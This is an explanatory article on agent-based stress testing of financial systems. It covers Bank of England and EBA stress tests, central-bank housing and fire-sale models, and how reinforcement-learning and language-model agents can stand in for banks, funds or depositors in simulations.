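# Agent-based stress testing of financial systems with AI decision-makers

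## How stress tests treat behaviour, and what an AI agent is

A stress test estimates losses and reactions in a financial firm or system under a severe but plausible scenario. Supervisors run these tests to find out whether banks have enough capital to keep lending through a deep recession or a market crash. Since 2014, the Bank of England has regularly tested the largest British banks together against a common scenario. The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a similar exercise across the European Union. It plans to start the next one in January 2027 and publish the results by the end of July.

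Stress tests model losses better than they model behaviour. Supervisors have long records of how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, but they know much less about how banks, funds and customers would react as losses arrived, including who would sell, who would stop lending to whom, and who would ask for their money back. These reactions can turn a bad month into a crisis. AI is relevant to them either because firms hand some of these decisions to AI systems or because an AI system might imitate the people who make them.

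### A bank stress test, step by step

A stress test starts with a scenario. In the scenario for the Bank of England's 2025 test, geopolitical tension breaks up world trade and drives up energy prices. Within five years, UK output falls 5 per cent, unemployment peaks at 8.5 per cent, house prices drop 28 per cent and the Bank's own interest rate reaches 8 per cent (*Stress testing the UK banking system*, 2025). The scenario is not a forecast, and the Bank makes the shocks larger when it judges that risks have been building up and smaller once they have passed.

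Seven banking groups, which together do about 75 per cent of bank lending to the UK economy, then run the scenario through their own models. They estimate how many borrowers will default, how much of each bad loan they will recover and how much their trading positions will lose. They also project income, because a bank still earns interest and fees in a recession and those earnings absorb the first losses. The Bank of England makes its own estimates and adjusts the banks' figures where it disagrees.

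The main result is the ratio of a bank's Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital to its risk-weighted assets. CET1 capital is broadly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses while the bank stays open. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily.

A hypothetical bank has £14 billion of CET1 capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14 per cent. In the first year of the recession, it loses £5 billion on loans and £1 billion on trading, and earns £3 billion from interest and fees after running costs. Ignoring tax and dividends, its capital falls to 14 − 5 − 1 + 3 = £11 billion. The remaining borrowers have become riskier, so their loans carry heavier weights and risk-weighted assets grow to £110 billion. The ratio is now 11/110, or 10 per cent. If the bank's minimum is 7 per cent, it needs £7.7 billion of capital and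 has £3.3 billion to spare.

The real figures for 2025 were close to this. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the seven groups' combined ratio fell from 14.5 per cent to a low of 11.0 per cent in the first year, above the combined minimum of 6.2 per cent. Income less expenses added 3.3 percentage points, while loan losses, trading losses and everything else subtracted 6.8. Barclays fell to 9.3 per cent, the lowest of any participant but still above its minimum of 7.2 per cent.

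Supervisors then use the result to judge how much capital each bank should hold. In Britain it informs a bank-specific buffer on top of the minimum, though no formula converts a bad result into a bigger buffer. In 2025 no bank had to strengthen its capital. The EBA sets no pass mark, and national authorities and the European Central Bank use the figures in their regular review of each bank.

### What banks may assume about their own conduct

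The invented bank could have reported a higher capital ratio by assuming it would shrink. If it had let £20 billion of risk-weighted loans run off without replacing them, it would have finished with 11/90, or 12.2 per cent. That ratio leaves out the effect on borrowers who lost their credit, and if every bank did the same, the recession would be deeper than the one in the scenario. Supervisors therefore restrict what a bank may assume about its own conduct.

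The EBA's restriction is the bluntest. Under the draft methodology in the EBA's *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), every bank must assume a static balance sheet for all three years of the scenario. When a loan or bond matures, the bank replaces it with one of the same type, currency, credit quality and original maturity. The bank keeps the same business mix and geographical range, with zero growth. It may not count on raising capital after the starting date, or on selling a division, even if it has already signed the contract. There are no exemptions, even for banks partway through a restructuring plan agreed with the European Commission.

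The British stress test allows banks' balance sheets to change but prescribes the direction. Under the Bank of England's guidance for participants (2025), each bank must keep its share of the main kinds of UK lending at or above its level at the end of 2024. Total lending to the UK economy grows by more than 6.5 per cent over the scenario. Banks may propose to cut dividends, bonuses or costs, and the Bank of England judges case by case whether the proposals are credible. When banks set money aside for future loan losses, they must assume perfect foresight, as though they could see all five years of the scenario on the first day.

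These rules are sensible for testing whether a bank has enough capital to keep lending, but they do not test whether it would keep lending, and there is evidence that it might not. The Bank of England reports that during the Covid pandemic banks were reluctant to draw on capital buffers that the authorities had not expressly released. It adds that if banks cut credit abruptly to protect their buffers, companies could fail for lack of finance and the banks' own losses would grow. A test that fixes lending in advance cannot reproduce this feedback between credit cuts and bank losses.

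This kind of stress test also cannot produce feedback between firms. Each bank takes the scenario's prices as given and calculates its own losses. If the banks' combined response would push prices lower still, the calculation leaves out the effect of that extra fall on the banks. This can happen in a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and so causes further losses and more selling. Supervisors can allow for such effects through added assumptions. The EBA has each bank assume that between two and five of its most vulnerable large trading counterparties default, and scenario designers can deepen the initial fall in prices. But they then need to know in advance how large the amplification would be, which is what the test should help them find out.

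### Asking the firms: the system-wide exploratory scenario

In autumn 2022, British pension schemes and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to help the schemes match their assets to future pensions, sold about £38 billion of UK government bonds, or gilts, in three weeks. A bank stress test would not have covered these sellers because they were not banks. In June 2023, the Bank of England launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, a stress test that covers many kinds of firm at once and follows how their reactions affect one another. The Bank says it was the first of its kind anywhere.

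Around 50 firms took part in the exercise: banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives (Bank of England, 2024). In the ten-business-day scenario, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. All firms started from their real positions on 31 October 2023.

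In the first round, firms outside banking modelled the shock day by day and reported what they would do and why, while banks reported how they would treat those firms as clients. The Bank of England added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for transactions where the two sides expected different things. Before the second round, it met the participants to share its findings, in particular that selling could overwhelm the corporate bond market and that some firms were counting on loans they might not get. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' first-round behaviour, with larger falls in corporate bond prices and tighter credit, and asked what they would change.

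They mostly changed little. Pension schemes were selling corporate bonds under instructions agreed in advance to top up their LDI funds, and they kept selling at the lower prices. Insurers sold slightly less and banks slightly more. Most banks said they would cut how much of these bonds they would buy and hold for a while by at least a fifth, but a few were willing to hold as much or more, so the total barely fell and came to depend on three large buyers. Some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds in the second week. Sell orders without a buyer fell from about £3 billion to about £2 billion, so prices would still have had to fall further. The Bank called this a "jump to illiquidity".

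The gilt market held up better, and banks and hedge funds could absorb the sales of about £4.7 billion. But those sales used up 70 per cent of what banks were willing to take on before demanding a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and another half a billion pounds of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

More than half of the participating fund managers regarded extra repo (short-term borrowing against securities) as a way to raise urgent cash. Over a third of those managers would have been unable to get it from any bank in the exercise for at least one of their funds. The banks had the money, but each thought it prudent to hold back because it was worried about its clients' credit in an uncertain market. Other firms cut their risk while still far from any limit, only because they did not know what was coming next.

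Firms predicted one another's actions well when a contract or formula determined them, such as how much collateral a firm would demand after a given price move, and less well when the actions depended on judgement. They also got some formula-based actions wrong. The typical bank that clears trades for clients expected its clearing houses to demand nine times as much extra initial margin (the deposit against future losses) as the clearing houses themselves expected to demand.

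All this is evidence of what firms said they would do. The Bank of England acknowledges that in a live crisis the people in charge at banks might be more cautious than their submissions. The sample leaned towards large firms, and the exercise had only two rounds. Orders were still unfilled at the end of the second, so a third might have looked different. The results also became outdated quickly. Hedge funds had been net lenders in the gilt repo market on the starting date, but by November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that by then a similar shock, together with a 10 per cent cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could lead to up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise.

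A second exercise, launched in December 2025, is under way (Bank of England, *System-wide exploratory scenario*). It covers private markets, where companies raise finance such as private equity and private credit away from public exchanges. Forty-six firms agreed to take part, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), and the final report is due in 2027. The scenario runs for five years, compared with two weeks in the first exercise.

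### Agent-based models, reinforcement learning and language models

Exercises like these take well over a year and cannot be repeated every time hedge funds change their positions, whereas a computer model can. The Bank of England says that models suit the study of system-wide dynamics but struggle to capture complex behaviour under stress, and that this has limited their influence on policy. Real firms give rich answers but only twice, while a model can produce crude answers as often as needed. AI agents are interesting here mainly because they might improve this trade-off.

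An agent-based model (ABM) is a simulation in which the actions and interactions of many individual decision-makers produce the behaviour of the whole system. Turrell, writing for the Bank of England, describes the method as explaining a system by simulating each agent in it. In a financial ABM, an agent might be a bank, a fund or a household, with a balance sheet and a decision rule that turns its observations into actions. If *o*(*i*,*t*) is what agent *i* observes at time *t*, such as prices, its own losses and a demand for collateral, then its action is *a*(*i*,*t*) = *f*ᵢ(*o*(*i*,*t*)), where *f*ᵢ is its decision rule. The program collects all the agents' actions, uses them to calculate new prices and balance sheets, shows each agent its new situation and repeats. The two rounds of the Bank's exercise were in effect two turns of this loop, with real risk managers supplying *f*. In most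 ABMs, a programmer writes *f* by hand, with rules such as "if borrowing exceeds twenty times capital, sell until it does not". Such a rule describes a pension scheme's pre-agreed selling instructions quite well, but it is a poor description of how a bank decides whether it still trusts a client. Central banks that already use ABMs have had to accept this limitation.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the handwritten rule with one that a computer finds by trial and error. The modeller specifies what the agent can observe, what it can do and a reward, which is a number it receives after each step. For a simulated fund, the reward might be the day's profit minus a penalty for breaching a risk limit. The RL agent begins by acting more or less at random. Over many thousands of simulated episodes, an algorithm adjusts its decision rule to raise the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,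 where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If selling early in a crash raises this total, the agent will probably learn to do it without being told to. This is useful, but the rule is fitted to the reward and the simulated market, either of which may be wrong. Learning is also harder when several RL agents learn in the same market, because each is adapting to opponents that are still changing.

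An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. At each turn, a program describes the agent's situation in words, for example that it manages a bond fund, its investors have withdrawn 8 per cent this week and prices are down, and lists the actions it can take. The model replies, the program extracts an action from the reply, and the simulation continues. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory, limits and software that turns the model into a working agent. The modeller usually supplies no reward and does no training inside the simulation. The agent's behaviour comes from the model's earlier training and the prompt, and it can respond to information no one has quantified, such as a rumour about a counterparty. However, rewording the prompt may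 change the behaviour, and the modeller cannot inspect the decision rule as they could a handwritten one.

### AI as the shock, AI as the decision-maker

People use "AI stress testing" to mean two different exercises. A headline such as Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) could describe either.

In one, AI is the source of the economic shock. Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the central bank planned to war-game a surge of job losses and business failures caused by AI, and would consider adding the resulting loan defaults to its bank stress tests. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) already includes a version of this shock, in which fear of disruption by AI lowers the value of software companies, hardware shortages and expensive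 energy slow AI development, and technology shares lose half their value by the second year. Investment in AI is another source of risk. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade ratings. A supervisor can test for all of these dangers with the methods already described, because AI enters as a path for unemployment or share prices and does not change how banks make decisions.

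In the other exercise, AI makes some of the decisions. The shock may have nothing to do with technology and could be the same jump in gilt yields as in the Bank's 2024 exercise, but an AI system decides whether a fund sells, whether a bank renews a client's repo or whether a household moves its savings. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give a reason this difference matters in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The two Federal Reserve economists consider AI systems that take consequential actions rather than only make predictions. They show mathematically that when many such agents run on one underlying model, adding more agents does not reduce their common exposure to its faults. Their parameters are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to data from real deployments and markets as the central open problem.

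Agent-based stress testing with AI decision-makers refers to this second exercise. The two can overlap, as when AI-run funds have to respond to a crash in AI shares, but a scenario for the crash would not specify how the funds respond.

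## Agent-based models that central banks already use

Central banks have built agent-based models for about two decades, mostly with handwritten decision rules and no AI. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work at 24 central banks and seven other public bodies, including the International Monetary Fund. It sorts the work into research connected to a central bank's duties, technical research on the method, and use in policy. The first models were of payment systems, but since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, most of the research has been about financial stability.

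The policy category matters most here, because a central bank can publish a paper about a model without relying on it. The survey assigns a paper to an institution if even one author worked there. Central banks sometimes don't disclose which models they used in their policy work, so the survey can list only the disclosed uses. The Hungarian central bank's liquidity stress test includes a model of contagion between banks, and the central bank has published the results regularly since 2016. The European Central Bank has used such models to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and the Bank of England has used one to study landlords who buy with mortgages. Spain's central bank first used a model of contagion between banks in its financial stability report in autumn 2024.

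A stricter definition of agent-based models would shorten the list. The survey by Borsos and colleagues includes system-wide stress tests and most network models, which trace losses along the links between firms. The Bank of England's exploratory scenario therefore counts, although real firms made the decisions in it. Borsos and colleagues also build these models, so their view that the method is effective is not an independent assessment.

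Central banks acknowledge the limits of agent-based models. Behavioural rules are hard to write without the standard assumptions of economics, and parameters are hard to set where data are scarce. Large models need a lot of computing power and staff who can program. Tracing a result back to the behaviour that caused it also takes a great deal of work. This is a serious problem for a supervisor, who would struggle to justify a tougher rule for funds if nobody could explain the simulated crash used as evidence.

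### Housing markets, one household at a time

Agent-based models work well for housing because a limit on mortgage lending affects first-time buyers, landlords and families moving house differently, and each group's response changes the prices the others face.

In 2016, the Bank of England published the first agent-based housing model built at a central bank, by Baptista and colleagues. Its agents are renters, first-time buyers, home movers and buy-to-let investors, who age, earn and trade homes. According to Mérő, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *A High Resolution Agent-based Model of the Hungarian Housing Market*, the British model's houses differ only in a single measure of quality. Each household sets the most it will pay and buys the best house on offer below that price. These choices produce booms and busts without any outside shock, and the investors make them larger. The model was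 used to test a limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income, like the one the Bank of England introduced in 2014. The limit made the simulated housing cycle milder.

Other central banks adapted the model to Denmark, Italy and Spain. Borsos and colleagues report that lending limits had the same main effects in these studies: households borrow less, fewer of them default, and house prices fluctuate less. The limits burden first-time buyers more than others, and limits on owner-occupiers can also affect the rental market. However, the housing models leave out the rest of the economy, so a fall in house prices cannot lead to job losses. In 2025, researchers including staff of the British and Spanish central banks combined the British housing model with a model of the wider economy to fill this gap.

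The Hungarian model is far more detailed. Mérő and colleagues at the Hungarian central bank represent all 4 million households in the country, using credit, pension and property sales records. The data include all of the country's roughly 700,000 housing loans, according to a presentation by Borsos. Each simulated flat has a size, a state of repair and a neighbourhood.

Each household chooses a flat using a utility function rather than a fixed instruction such as "buy the best flat you can afford". The function is a formula for how much the household values different features of a flat relative to other spending, and the modellers fitted it to the home the household lives in. Suppose a household values a flat at 40 million forints, the price is 34 million and renovation would cost 2 million. Buying would leave it 4 million better off. A larger surplus makes the household more likely to make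 an offer and increases the amount it offers. To borrow, it must stay within the limits on loan size and repayments, have enough income left to live on, and have had no defaulted loan in the past five years. The bank lends more freely in good times than in bad.

These rules produce a cycle. When flats are scarce, households search longer and become less fussy about price and quality, which pushes prices up. Eventually buyers reach the limit of what they can borrow and prices level off. Once the impatient households have bought, the market loosens again.

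Starting from 2018, the model reproduced the number of sales and the path of prices in most Hungarian regions over the next two years. It also matched the volume of new housing loans and how they were spread across income groups. The match is good and unusually detailed, but those two years included no housing crash, so it is weak evidence of how the same households would behave in one. The central bank has used the model to study loan limits, higher utility bills, construction costs and interest rates.

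### A fire sale with two banks

Borsos and colleagues describe a 2018 Bank of England model of the corporate bond market in which investors withdraw money from funds and the funds sell bonds to pay them. In the model, a larger share of passive funds raised the risk of extreme jumps in yields. Spreading withdrawals over a longer period reduced the shock when outflows were unusually large.

The basic mechanism needs only two agents, here two hypothetical banks. Each holds assets of 100, with debt of 95 and equity of 5. Both own the same kind of bond and follow the same decision rule of keeping assets at 20 times equity. When the bond's price falls by 1 per cent, each bank has assets of 99 and still owes 95, so its equity is 4 and the rule allows it only 4 × 20 = 80 of assets. It sells 19 to repay debt.

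If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01 per cent, the 38 units sold by the two banks lower it by another 0.38 per cent. (For simplicity, each sale goes through at the price before its own effect.) Each bank loses 0.38 per cent of its remaining 80, or about 0.30. Its equity falls to 3.70 and its permitted assets to 73.9, so it sells another 5.8. It then sells 1.6, and then 0.4. By the end, each bank has sold about 27 and the price has fallen by about 1.5 per cent instead of 1.

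A loss of 1 always forces a bank to sell 19, because the lost equity supported 20 of assets and the loss has already removed 1 of them. The size of each sale relative to the one before is therefore

*m* = *n* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *k*

where *n* is the number of banks, *L* is their target ratio of assets to equity, *A* is the assets each still holds and *k* is the fraction by which one unit sold lowers the price. After the first sale, *m* = 2 × 19 × 80 × 0.0001, or about 0.30. When *m* is below 1, each sale is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. When it is above 1, the sales grow. With these two banks, the change comes when each unit sold lowers the price by about 0.033 per cent.

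| Price fall per unit sold | *m* after first sale | First sale per bank | Second sale | Third sale | Outcome for each bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.30 | 19 | 5.8 | 1.6 | Keeps assets of about 72 |
| 0.05% | 1.52 | 19 | 28.9 | 27.2 | Keeps assets of about 7 |
| 0.1% | 3.04 | 19 | 57.8 | – | Insolvent after the second sale |

In the middle row, the loop escalates at first and stops only because the banks run out of assets to sell. In the bottom row, they run out of equity first.

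The danger also grows with the number of banks that follow the rule. With seven such banks instead of two, *m* rises above 1 even at the mildest price impact in the table. Lower leverage reduces the danger. If the two banks each started with equity of 10 and kept assets at 10 times equity, the first sale would be 9 and *m* would be 0.16.

But the selling rule has the biggest influence on the result. After the first price fall, each original bank has assets of 99 and equity of 4, a ratio of 24.75. If the banks sold only when this ratio passed 25, they would sell nothing and there would be no fire sale. The balance sheets and the shock are the same in both cases, so a modeller with perfect data on them could still get the wrong answer by assuming the wrong rule.

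### Banks, funds and insurers in the euro area

An ECB model runs a similar loop with thousands of balance sheets. *Banks and non-banks stressed* (Sydow, Fukker and colleagues) extends an earlier ECB model of banks and investment funds to include insurers. It covers 166 banking groups, 10,555 funds and 18 national insurance sectors. Only about 1,500 of the funds have complete enough accounts to act as agents, and the others serve as counterparties. The model links the firms using detailed records of loans and securities holdings.

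Banks in this model do not aim for a fixed ratio of assets to equity. They and the other agents sell when they need cash, and each simulation proceeds as follows:

1. The scenario causes loan defaults and lowers the prices of bonds and shares.
2. Investors withdraw money from funds whose value has fallen, at a rate taken from earlier studies of how withdrawals respond to performance. Some policyholders cancel their life insurance and ask for their savings back.
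3. Banks in distress withdraw short-term loans from other banks, and other banks withdraw theirs from them. A solvent bank that still needs cash can borrow from one with cash to spare.
4. Any firm still short of cash redeems shares it holds in funds and sells securities, in proportion to what it owns.
5. The sales lower prices, which causes new losses and withdrawals. The program repeats the reactions until no further losses arise.

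The loop has to end, because only so many firms can default and prices cannot fall below a floor.

The agents follow deliberately simple rules. A fund that needs cash sells a share of every asset it holds, whereas a real manager might sell the easiest assets first or borrow. No agent buys a bond because it has become cheap, so the estimate of how far sales move prices has to account for every possible buyer. In the Bank of England's exercise with real firms, some insurers and pension schemes did buy bonds in the second week. The ECB researchers guard against optimism by using price impacts from the severe end of the estimated range.

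The researchers tested the model on a climate scenario in which governments do little beyond their current policies, and added withdrawals by insurance customers. Losses totalled 2.29 per cent of the system's assets, about 60 per cent of them caused by the agents' reactions. But the withdrawals, which the researchers say drove these later losses, were an illustrative assumption unconnected to the climate scenario. Funds also suffered most of the later losses. For banks alone, the researchers' figures imply that reactions caused only about 14 per cent of total losses.

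Many life insurance contracts share investment profits with customers, so when assets lose value the insurer owes its customers less. This reduction, which a model of insurers' assets alone would leave out, cut insurers' losses by almost half and the whole system's by 7.6 per cent. The effect was greater when the researchers made the market shock seven to ten times larger, because it kept some insurers from defaulting and having their portfolios liquidated.

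The ECB has since applied the approach to a real supervisory exercise. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the results that banks produced under the European Banking Authority's scenario. It then simulates how 96 banks, about 21,000 funds and the euro area's insurers would react. The initial shock lowered banks' average CET1 ratio by 2.39 percentage points. The reactions lowered it by another 0.29 points, mainly because funds sold shares to meet withdrawals, which pushed down prices and caused losses for everyone else who owned those shares.

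Including these reactions adds 12 per cent to banks' losses, a modest correction to a test that ignores them. The result also depends heavily on other assumptions. Grassi and colleagues estimate that if banks had hedged 10 percentage points less of their market risk, their ratio would have fallen by another 40 basis points, more than from all the contagion combined. The 29 basis points also follow from the rules above, and would change if funds held their assets for longer or investors withdrew their money sooner.

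### The Bank of Canada's model of a whole economy

The ECB model covers a brief period of stress and takes the wider economy as given. *CANVAS*, by Hommes, He and colleagues, describes a Bank of Canada model that simulates the economy quarter by quarter. The model has firms in 19 industries, workers who differ in age, sex and the industry they work in, a government, a central bank and a single commercial bank. Each simulated firm or person represents a hundred real ones. Most of the parameters come from Statistics Canada's figures on businesses, jobs and trade between industries.

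Every firm starts by forecasting growth and inflation. Its inflation forecast is roughly α × (last quarter's inflation) + β, and it re-estimates α and β each quarter as new data arrive. A firm that sold out then raises its price if it charges less than its competitors, or produces more if it charges more than they do. A firm with unsold stock cuts its price if it charges more than its competitors, or cuts production if it charges less. Firms also pass on higher wages and material costs. The modellers chose these rules partly because surveys of managers and laboratory experiments suggest that people set prices and output in similar ways.

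Hommes and colleagues tested CANVAS's forecasts over 2010–2019 against those of ToTEM, the Bank of Canada's main conventional model, and of simple statistical models. Their benchmark was a vector autoregression, which forecasts several economic series from their recent values. Three years ahead, CANVAS's typical error for GDP was a third smaller than the benchmark's, while ToTEM's was a third larger, but a formula using only GDP's past values also beat the benchmark, by 19 per cent. CANVAS did worse on inflation, where it was slightly less accurate than the benchmark at most horizons and ToTEM was slightly more accurate at every horizon. CANVAS's forecasts of household spending one quarter ahead were poor.

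The Bank of Canada also used CANVAS to understand the pandemic. The researchers fed in the actual fall in each industry's output in early 2020, followed by actual imports and exports up to the end of 2021. The simulation produced a burst of inflation, which they traced to the rebound in demand after lockdowns and to higher world commodity prices. This after-the-fact explanation does not show that the model could have predicted the inflation, because it used figures that nobody had in 2020.

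According to Borsos and colleagues, the Bank of Canada was the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy. It classes them as specialty models, for questions too complex for its main models. CANVAS, the Bank's agent-based model of the Canadian economy, would need substantial changes before it could be used for financial stress testing. It has only one commercial bank, so it cannot simulate contagion between banks. It also leaves out mortgages, although borrowing against homes makes up more than 80 per cent of Canadian household debt.

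### When fixed rules stop holding

In all these models, the modeller decides how the agents choose. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that patterns of behaviour estimated under an old policy may stop holding under a new one, because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

A behavioural rule estimated from past crises may no longer hold when policy changes. Suppose a modeller finds that in past crises banks sold bonds when their assets exceeded 20 times their equity. They may have sold because they feared breaching their capital requirements. If the supervisor now promises to relax those requirements in a crisis, banks may keep their bonds. A model with the old rule would still show them selling, and the supervisor could wrongly conclude that the promise was useless.

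New technology can cause the same error without any change in policy. The rate of fund withdrawals in the ECB model comes from studies of past investors, some of whom were slow or inattentive. If those investors let software that checked prices every minute decide when to withdraw, the old rate could be far too low. The model would not show this, because the investors' balance sheets would be the same as before.

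Modellers' most common reply is to let agents learn. Hommes and colleagues say that recent agent-based models try to meet the critique by borrowing rules from research on how people update their expectations. If a new policy makes inflation less persistent, firms in CANVAS will gradually notice and change their forecasts. The central bank in the model re-estimates its interest rate rule in the same way. This improves on fixed numbers, but learning changes only the numbers in the agents' rules. A simulated firm cannot learn to stockpile parts, for example, unless someone has programmed that option.

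Learning from the past is also least reliable in a crisis. Hommes and colleagues cite work by Catullo and colleagues (2022), in which firms used machine learning to predict their sales. The forecasts stayed unbiased as long as shocks were not massive, but stress tests examine the effects of massive shocks.

Another approach is to give agents goals and let them work out what to do. When a lending limit changes, a Hungarian household in the model by Mérő and colleagues compares the flats it can still afford and may choose differently. The modeller has to assume only that the household's tastes have stayed the same, which seems much safer than guessing its new choice. Borsos and colleagues describe a 2021 model that applies a similar idea to banks, letting them switch between targeting a fixed leverage ratio and maximising their expected utility. The boom-and-bust cycles were smaller than when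 every bank targeted leverage. But the banks could choose only between the two strategies the model's designers had given them.

Many conventional models address Lucas's critique by assuming that people understand the economy and respond optimally to any new policy. Defenders of simple rules can point to laboratory experiments, cited by Hommes and colleagues, in which people mostly extrapolated from the past instead. A simple rule may therefore describe people's current behavior better, even if it is more likely to fail after a policy change.

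Another approach is to accept that the rules will be partly wrong and look for policies that work anyway. INET Oxford, an economics research institute, reports on work by Agrawal and colleagues that uses an adversarial form of reinforcement learning to find policies that still perform well when the simulation differs from reality. Joel Dyer, one of the researchers, calls it a first step. Supervisors can already do a cruder version by running the same shock with several plausible selling rules and checking whether the conclusion holds. In the two-bank example it would not, because moving the threshold from 20 to 25 removes the fire sale.

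Borsos and colleagues expect that AI agents will free modellers from specifying precise behavioural rules in advance. Economists at the Bank of Italy have already put reinforcement-learning agents into a model of the whole economy.

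## The roles an AI agent can play in a model

An AI agent can serve as a learned decision rule for a firm or household that optimises a stated goal, as the RL agents do in the Bank of Italy's model. The rule represents what the firm or household would do if it pursued that goal competently. The modeller has to check that training found a good rule, which is easiest in simple cases with a known best answer, and that real firms or households have that goal.

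A stand-in is an AI agent that represents a human decision-maker, such as a depositor deciding whether to believe a rumour. Modellers hope that a language model has learned enough from human writing to imitate roughly how people hesitate, panic or follow others. A replica represents an AI system that firms or customers use or may later use, such as software that moves a company's cash between banks.

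*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents a simulated stock market for LLM agents, built with two uses in mind. If the agents trade as people do, they could replace human participants in market experiments. If they trade differently, the differences matter for financial stability, because some investors already use LLM-based strategies.

The type of AI does not determine an agent's role in the model. An RL agent is a replica if a trading firm has deployed the same algorithm, and a modeller could ask an LLM to act as a profit-maximising firm.

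### One depositor, two roles

Two papers from 2026 simulate bank runs with LLM depositors.

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) aim to make simulated depositors behave like people. They give the depositors different attitudes to risk and different levels of trust in what others say. They base the network through which depositors hear from one another on Twitter activity during the American bank failures of March 2023. They then compare the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory bank-run experiment.

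Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, want to know whether AI agents that act for customers could bring down a viable bank. They compare seven LLMs with one another, not with people. Yet they prompt the model to simulate the behaviour of a single depositor, which makes it a stand-in for a person.

With small changes, either team's code could run the other's experiment, but evidence that an agent suits one experiment would not show that it suits the other. Suppose LLM depositors withdraw 80 per cent of the time after a rumour, while people in a laboratory do so 30 per cent of the time. The agent is then a poor stand-in for people, but it may still be an accurate replica of the software that customers use, since a replica should be judged against that software. An agent that matched people exactly would likewise be a poor replica of a banking app that blocks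 large transfers.

A stand-in therefore needs human data, such as choices people made in laboratory experiments, surveys, and records of withdrawals in past bank runs. A replica needs data on which AI models and scaffolds customers use, how many customers share the same one, and what those systems did when prices fell. Nagaraj and Lee lacked this data. Fu and colleagues' simulated depositors do not copy any particular product, so they are at most replicas of one that customers might use later.

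The two roles also call for opposite treatment of variety. If a thousand stand-ins all give the same answer, something is wrong, because people differ, but the same result from a thousand replicas may be the main finding, since a thousand customers may all use one assistant. A modeller who gave the replicas invented personalities to make them look more realistic could remove the risk under study.

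### People who follow AI advice

Many current products give advice and leave the decision to a person. Fu and colleagues mention Ant Group's Ma Xiaocai, which recommends investments to tens of millions of users of the Alipay payment app, and Intuit's Credit Karma app in ChatGPT, which suggests credit products. A model of these customers needs a replica of the tool and a stand-in for the person. If *o* is what the person observes and *g*(*o*) is the tool's advice, the person's action is *a* = *f*(*o*, *g*(*o*)), where *f* is the person's decision rule.

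Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors and 600 of them consult the same AI assistant, which tells them to withdraw. Half of the 600 follow the advice. The other 700 depositors, including the 300 who ignore the advice, each have a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing anyway. The expected number of withdrawals is therefore 300 + 70 = 370. A model that left out the assistant would predict 100, and one in which the assistant made the decision for all 600 would predict 640.

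Most of that range comes from the share of people who follow the assistant's advice, which can't be measured by testing the assistant. Data from calm periods may not help much either, because someone who ignores an app's suggestions about savings accounts might act at once when it warns that their bank is failing.

### One simulated round

An LLM agent can take over one of the banks in the earlier fire-sale example. Bank A keeps its old rule, and an LLM agent now runs Bank B. The first price fall has just left each bank with assets of 99 and equity of 4. One round then goes like this:

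1. The program writes Bank B's state as text: its balance sheet, the price fall, its usual target, any news and the actions open to it.
2. The model answers, for example that it will sell 5 units because the fall may be temporary.
3. The program parses the answer into an order, "sell 5", and checks that Bank B has 5 units to sell.
4. The market clears. Bank A's rule makes it sell 19, so the banks sell 24 units between them and the price falls by another 0.24 per cent.
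5. The program updates both balance sheets. Bank A's new loss forces it to sell another 3.6 units, and Bank B's new position goes into its next prompt.

The size of Bank A's next sale now depends on Bank B's answer.

| Bank B's answer | Units both banks sell | Further price fall | Bank A's next forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 19 | 0.19% | 2.9 |
| Sell 5 | 24 | 0.24% | 3.6 |
| Sell 19, as under the old rule | 38 | 0.38% | 5.8 |
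| Sell everything | 118 | 1.18% | 17.9 |

The earlier formula for whether sales grow or die out works only if each bank has a fixed target, and Bank B no longer reliably has one. Results also vary between runs. Given the same prompt, the AI model might hold in seven runs out of ten and sell 19 units in the other three, so the modeller has to repeat the simulation and report the range of results. But Bank B can now react to news about Bank A. Ordinary code still computes prices and balance sheets.

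A working simulator also needs code that turns the model's answers into trades. In Lopez-Lira's market, the model returns its valuation, price forecast, order and reasons in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The software reduces orders that an agent cannot afford. Trading takes place in rounds because LLMs are too slow to trade in real time, and the program shuffles the agents' orders within each round so that no agent always goes first. This is fair, but it removes the advantage of acting quickly. That advantage matters in a fire sale, where the first seller gets the best price, and in a model of fast trading software, where speed is one of the main reasons to own the software.

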